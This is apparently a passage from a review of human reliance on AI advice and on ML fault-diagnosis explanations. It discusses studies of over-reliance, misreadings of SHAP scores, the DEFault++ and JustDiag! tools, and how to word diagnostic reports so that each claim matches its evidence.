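The aim is for people to follow correct advice and reject wrong advice, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls appropriate reliance. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. If most of the advice is correct, an explanation can make people's decisions more accurate just by getting them to follow advice more often, even if it doesn't help them tell correct advice from wrong advice.

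Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found this pattern in an experiment in which 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 advised them, and the researchers chose the cars so that its advice was right 75% of the time. Participants followed correct advice more often with written explanations (74.6% of the time) than without (69.9%). They rejected wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. No group was right more than 66.9% of the time, although participants would have been right 75% of the time if they had always followed the advice.

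The researchers also tested a more detailed display, which added separate assessments based on the car's photographs and its specifications. With this display, participants followed correct advice more often (74.7% instead of 69.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.8% instead of 41.9%). The change came from cars for which the two assessments agreed, although in this experiment the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not they agreed.

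Whether such a display helps depends on how often the advice is right. If $a$ is the share of advice that is right, $F$ the share of right advice that people follow and $R$ the share of wrong advice that they reject, then for a yes-or-no decision

$$\text{accuracy} = aF + (1-a)R$$

The detailed display raised $F$ by 4.9 percentage points and lowered $R$ by 6.1. If people reacted the same way at other values of $a$, the display would reduce accuracy whenever the advice was right less than about 55% of the time. DEFault++ gave the right root cause for only half of the real bugs it categorised. Choosing a repair is more complicated than a yes-or-no decision, but the calculation shows why a display that helps with a reliable model could do harm with a less reliable one.

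When a list shows high scores for two of DEFault++'s feature groups, a developer may also mistake them for independent evidence. The tool passes information between connected groups, so the same measurement can raise both scores.

Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts too. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public made decisions about tutoring, some of them with AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, people who saw it made more mistakes than people who had no suggestion, whether it came as a label, written reasoning or highlighted text. When the wrong suggestion was only a label, tutors made the wrong decision 66% of the time and members of the public 75.5% of the time.

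### Reading too much into a score

People can also misread an importance score when the diagnosis is correct. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) asked 316 people about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. About half of them saw SHAP-based importance scores for individual applicants, and the rest saw a different kind of explanation. Some questions could be answered from the scores, such as which factors had affected the result most. For questions that could not, such as whether increasing a factor would raise the applicant's result, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation", which was an option on every question.

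Participants received one of three kinds of help. Those with a chatbot used it while studying two example applicants, but not when they later answered questions about new ones. The table shows how often people who saw importance scores answered correctly.

| Help | Questions the scores can answer | Questions they cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| A brief note on what the scores mean | 67.6% | 28.7% |
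| A chatbot that explains the scores' limits | 79.2% | 49.7% |
| A chatbot that also provides a suitable explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% |

With the chatbots, accuracy also rose on the questions that the scores could answer, so the improvement did not come only from people choosing "cannot tell" more often. But people with a chatbot spent several extra minutes on the examples, so some of the improvement may come from practice.

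These questions were about the network, not the applicants' real finances. A mechanic who treats a high vibration score as a repair instruction goes further, using a score that describes the model to draw a conclusion about the machine. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues in SHAP's own documentation, warns against the tempting assumption that such tools also identify what to change to get a different outcome. DEFault relies on that assumption when it treats the feature with the highest SHAP score as the likely root cause.

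In *CoAX* (2026), a study of how 20 undergraduates reasoned with explanations, some students learned patterns in the importance scores and ignored the measured values. A fault report should therefore show each reading and its normal range next to its score. Without these, a mechanic could mistake a normal reading for a symptom because its score is high.

### Keeping the evidence with the diagnosis

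Showing people more of the evidence might help them question a diagnosis. *JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of language-model agents that investigates failures in data centres and keeps a structured record of its reasoning. The record links each piece of evidence to a particular stretch of the measurements. It also contains findings, which interpret the evidence, and hypotheses about the cause. The system breaks each hypothesis into claims that agents can check separately, such as "the connections increased before the load did". An agent marks each claim as supported, contradicted or undecided.

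A hypothesis's score is the total support for its claims minus the total contradiction, weighted by the agents' confidence and each claim's priority. The system can close a case as resolved or provisionally resolved, ask for more evidence, or mark the case as stalled. For a stalled case, it still gives a preferred hypothesis, the remaining alternatives and a suggested next check.

Bi and colleagues compared JustDiag! with a version of the same system without this structure on 66 real incidents. A language model graded the final diagnosis (the outcome score) and the recorded reasoning (the process score) against accounts by the data centre's engineers. The structure raised the outcome score from 51.0 to 57.7 and the process score from 44.0 to 50.5. It also increased the average time per incident from 316 to 457 seconds.

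They then tested the system on ten of the incidents with parts of it removed. Without the links from findings to evidence, the process score fell from 53.8 to 35.4, but the outcome score fell only from 53.6 to 49.1. A diagnosis can therefore sound almost as good when nobody can trace it to the measurements. Removing the links lowers the process score partly by definition, because evidence grounding is one of the five qualities it averages. The drop in the outcome score is small compared with the variation between incidents, which had a standard deviation of more than 20 points.

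One incident shows the benefit of leaving a case open. A flood of connections overwhelmed a server and slowed its storage. The version without the structure identified the disks as the cause and marked the case as resolved. JustDiag! listed overload from the connections as the most likely cause, kept storage and memory faults as alternatives, and marked the case as stalled because one check was missing.

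In another incident, JustDiag! marked the case as resolved and identified heavy disk writing as the cause. It had checked every claim for this hypothesis and recorded no important conflicts. According to the engineers' account, the cause was a burst of network traffic, which led to other resource problems. The system's two initial alternatives concerned the processor and memory swapping, not network traffic. Such a record can show that a hypothesis was better supported than the listed alternatives, but the true cause may not be on the list. The engineers' accounts can be wrong too, and the study did not test whether the records help people make better repairs.

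### Matching the wording to the evidence

A report should identify whether each claim is about the diagnosing model or the diagnosed system, and include only claims that the evidence supports.

| Wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "The model relied on this measurement." | Replacing the measurement with other realistic values changes the model's output. |
| "This measurement is abnormal." | The reading is outside the range of healthy runs under the same conditions. |
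| "This component is worth inspecting first." | On earlier faults with known sources, starting with the top-ranked component found the fault sooner than a simple rule, such as following the fault category. |
| "This defect could have caused the failure." | Engineers know how the defect would produce these symptoms, or have reproduced them by injecting it. |
| "Repairing this component stops the failure." | The failure disappears after this repair, but not after an unrelated repair under the same conditions. |
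| "This defect caused the failure." | Inspection finds the defect, repairing it alone stops the failure, and further checks rule out that the repair merely compensates for another defect. |

The last statement does not depend on the first, because a mechanic who finds a clogged nozzle and passes these tests by clearing it knows the cause, whatever the model relied on. The results for DEFault++ on real bugs support describing the fault category as "worth inspecting first", but do not yet support this for the feature groups.

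Even the first statement should include the method used to calculate the importance scores, because different methods can rank the same measurements differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The report should also give the baseline the measurement was compared with, such as its average value in healthy runs.

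Some of DEFault++'s groups have no component to inspect. Training dynamics covers the loss and memory use of the whole run, and validation performance covers accuracy and calibration. Jahan and colleagues state that developers should treat a high score for these model-wide groups as supporting evidence rather than as a sign of the faulty component. The same applies to representation drift, which compares layers across the model. A report could list these groups separately from the components, but it should keep every group's original percentage. If training dynamics scores 60%, attention 25% and the QKV group 15%, dropping training dynamics and rescaling the rest would raise attention to 62.5% without any new evidence about it.

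The percentages also hide evidence against the diagnosis. DEFault++ gives a score of zero to any group that favours the alternative root cause, then scales the remaining scores to add up to 100%. Two runs with very different evidence can therefore have the same percentages.

| Run | Contributions of groups A, B and C | Scores shown | Gap between the two root causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear case | +6, +2, 0 | 75%, 25%, 0% | 8 |
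| Close call | +0.6, +0.2, −0.7 | 75%, 25%, 0% | 0.1 |

In the second run, group C almost reverses the diagnosis, but a developer who sees only the scores would think it irrelevant. Showing the gap, the alternative root cause and the groups that support it would reveal the difference. DEFault++ already calculates all of these.

### One report, rewritten

Suppose the vibration classifier for the cutting machine raises an alarm while the head is vibrating but not hot. An overclaiming report might read:

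> Root cause: clogged nozzle. Vibration caused the fault (importance 100%). Replace the nozzle.

The classifier did rely entirely on vibration, but the report turns this into a cause and then recommends a repair that doesn't follow from it. A better version would be:

> The nozzle may be clogged. The model relied on vibration, which is well above normal for this job. The head temperature is normal, which counts against a clog because a clogged nozzle usually overheats the head. A loose mounting bolt would explain both readings. Check the bolt first. If it is tight, measure the coolant flow through the nozzle.

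The importance scores could not have shown the evidence against a clog, because the classifier does not use temperature. Someone who knows how the machine behaves has to add that evidence, and can use the same knowledge to propose the alternative explanation and the test that distinguishes the two.

In the cache scenario from the developer study, DEFault++ reported a failure to discard outdated entries. The report could have listed late updates as an alternative and included a check for whether the current token's entry is in the cache when the model computes attention. That check would have exposed the real bug. Since the nearest alternative is not always right and cache faults have only five root causes, the report could list all five.

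### The cost of caution

Developers may object that cautious wording makes a diagnosis less useful. Someone with a failed training run needs a place to start, and a tool that attaches "may" to every statement doesn't help them decide which ones to trust. Some evidence supports this objection. People who used the chatbot that only explained the limits of importance scores rated the scores as less detailed than did people who had just a brief note. In Jahan and colleagues' study, participants did better with DEFault++'s plainly stated diagnoses even when the root cause was wrong.

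When Xuan and colleagues' chatbot followed its warning with an explanation that could answer the question, the ratings recovered and people recognised more of the scores' limits. This suggests that when a fault report states a limit, it should follow it with a test. "Check the bolt first" is as direct as "replace the nozzle", but it doesn't imply that the cause is known.

How much checking is worthwhile depends on the cost of a wrong repair. If the diagnosis is right with probability $p$, a wrong repair wastes $c$ minutes and a decisive test takes $t$ minutes, testing first saves time on average when

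$$t < (1-p)\,c$$

If the diagnosis is right half the time, a ten-minute test is worthwhile when a wrong repair would waste more than 20 minutes. Restarting a long training run would easily waste that much time. Changing one setting in a small program might not, so the developer could reasonably try the repair without testing first.

None of these experiments compared bold and cautious wording of the same fault diagnosis. Researchers could test this by giving developers the same correct and incorrect diagnoses in both styles, then counting correct repairs and measuring the time spent on wrong ones. If cautious wording slowed people down without preventing wrong repairs, the objection would be right.
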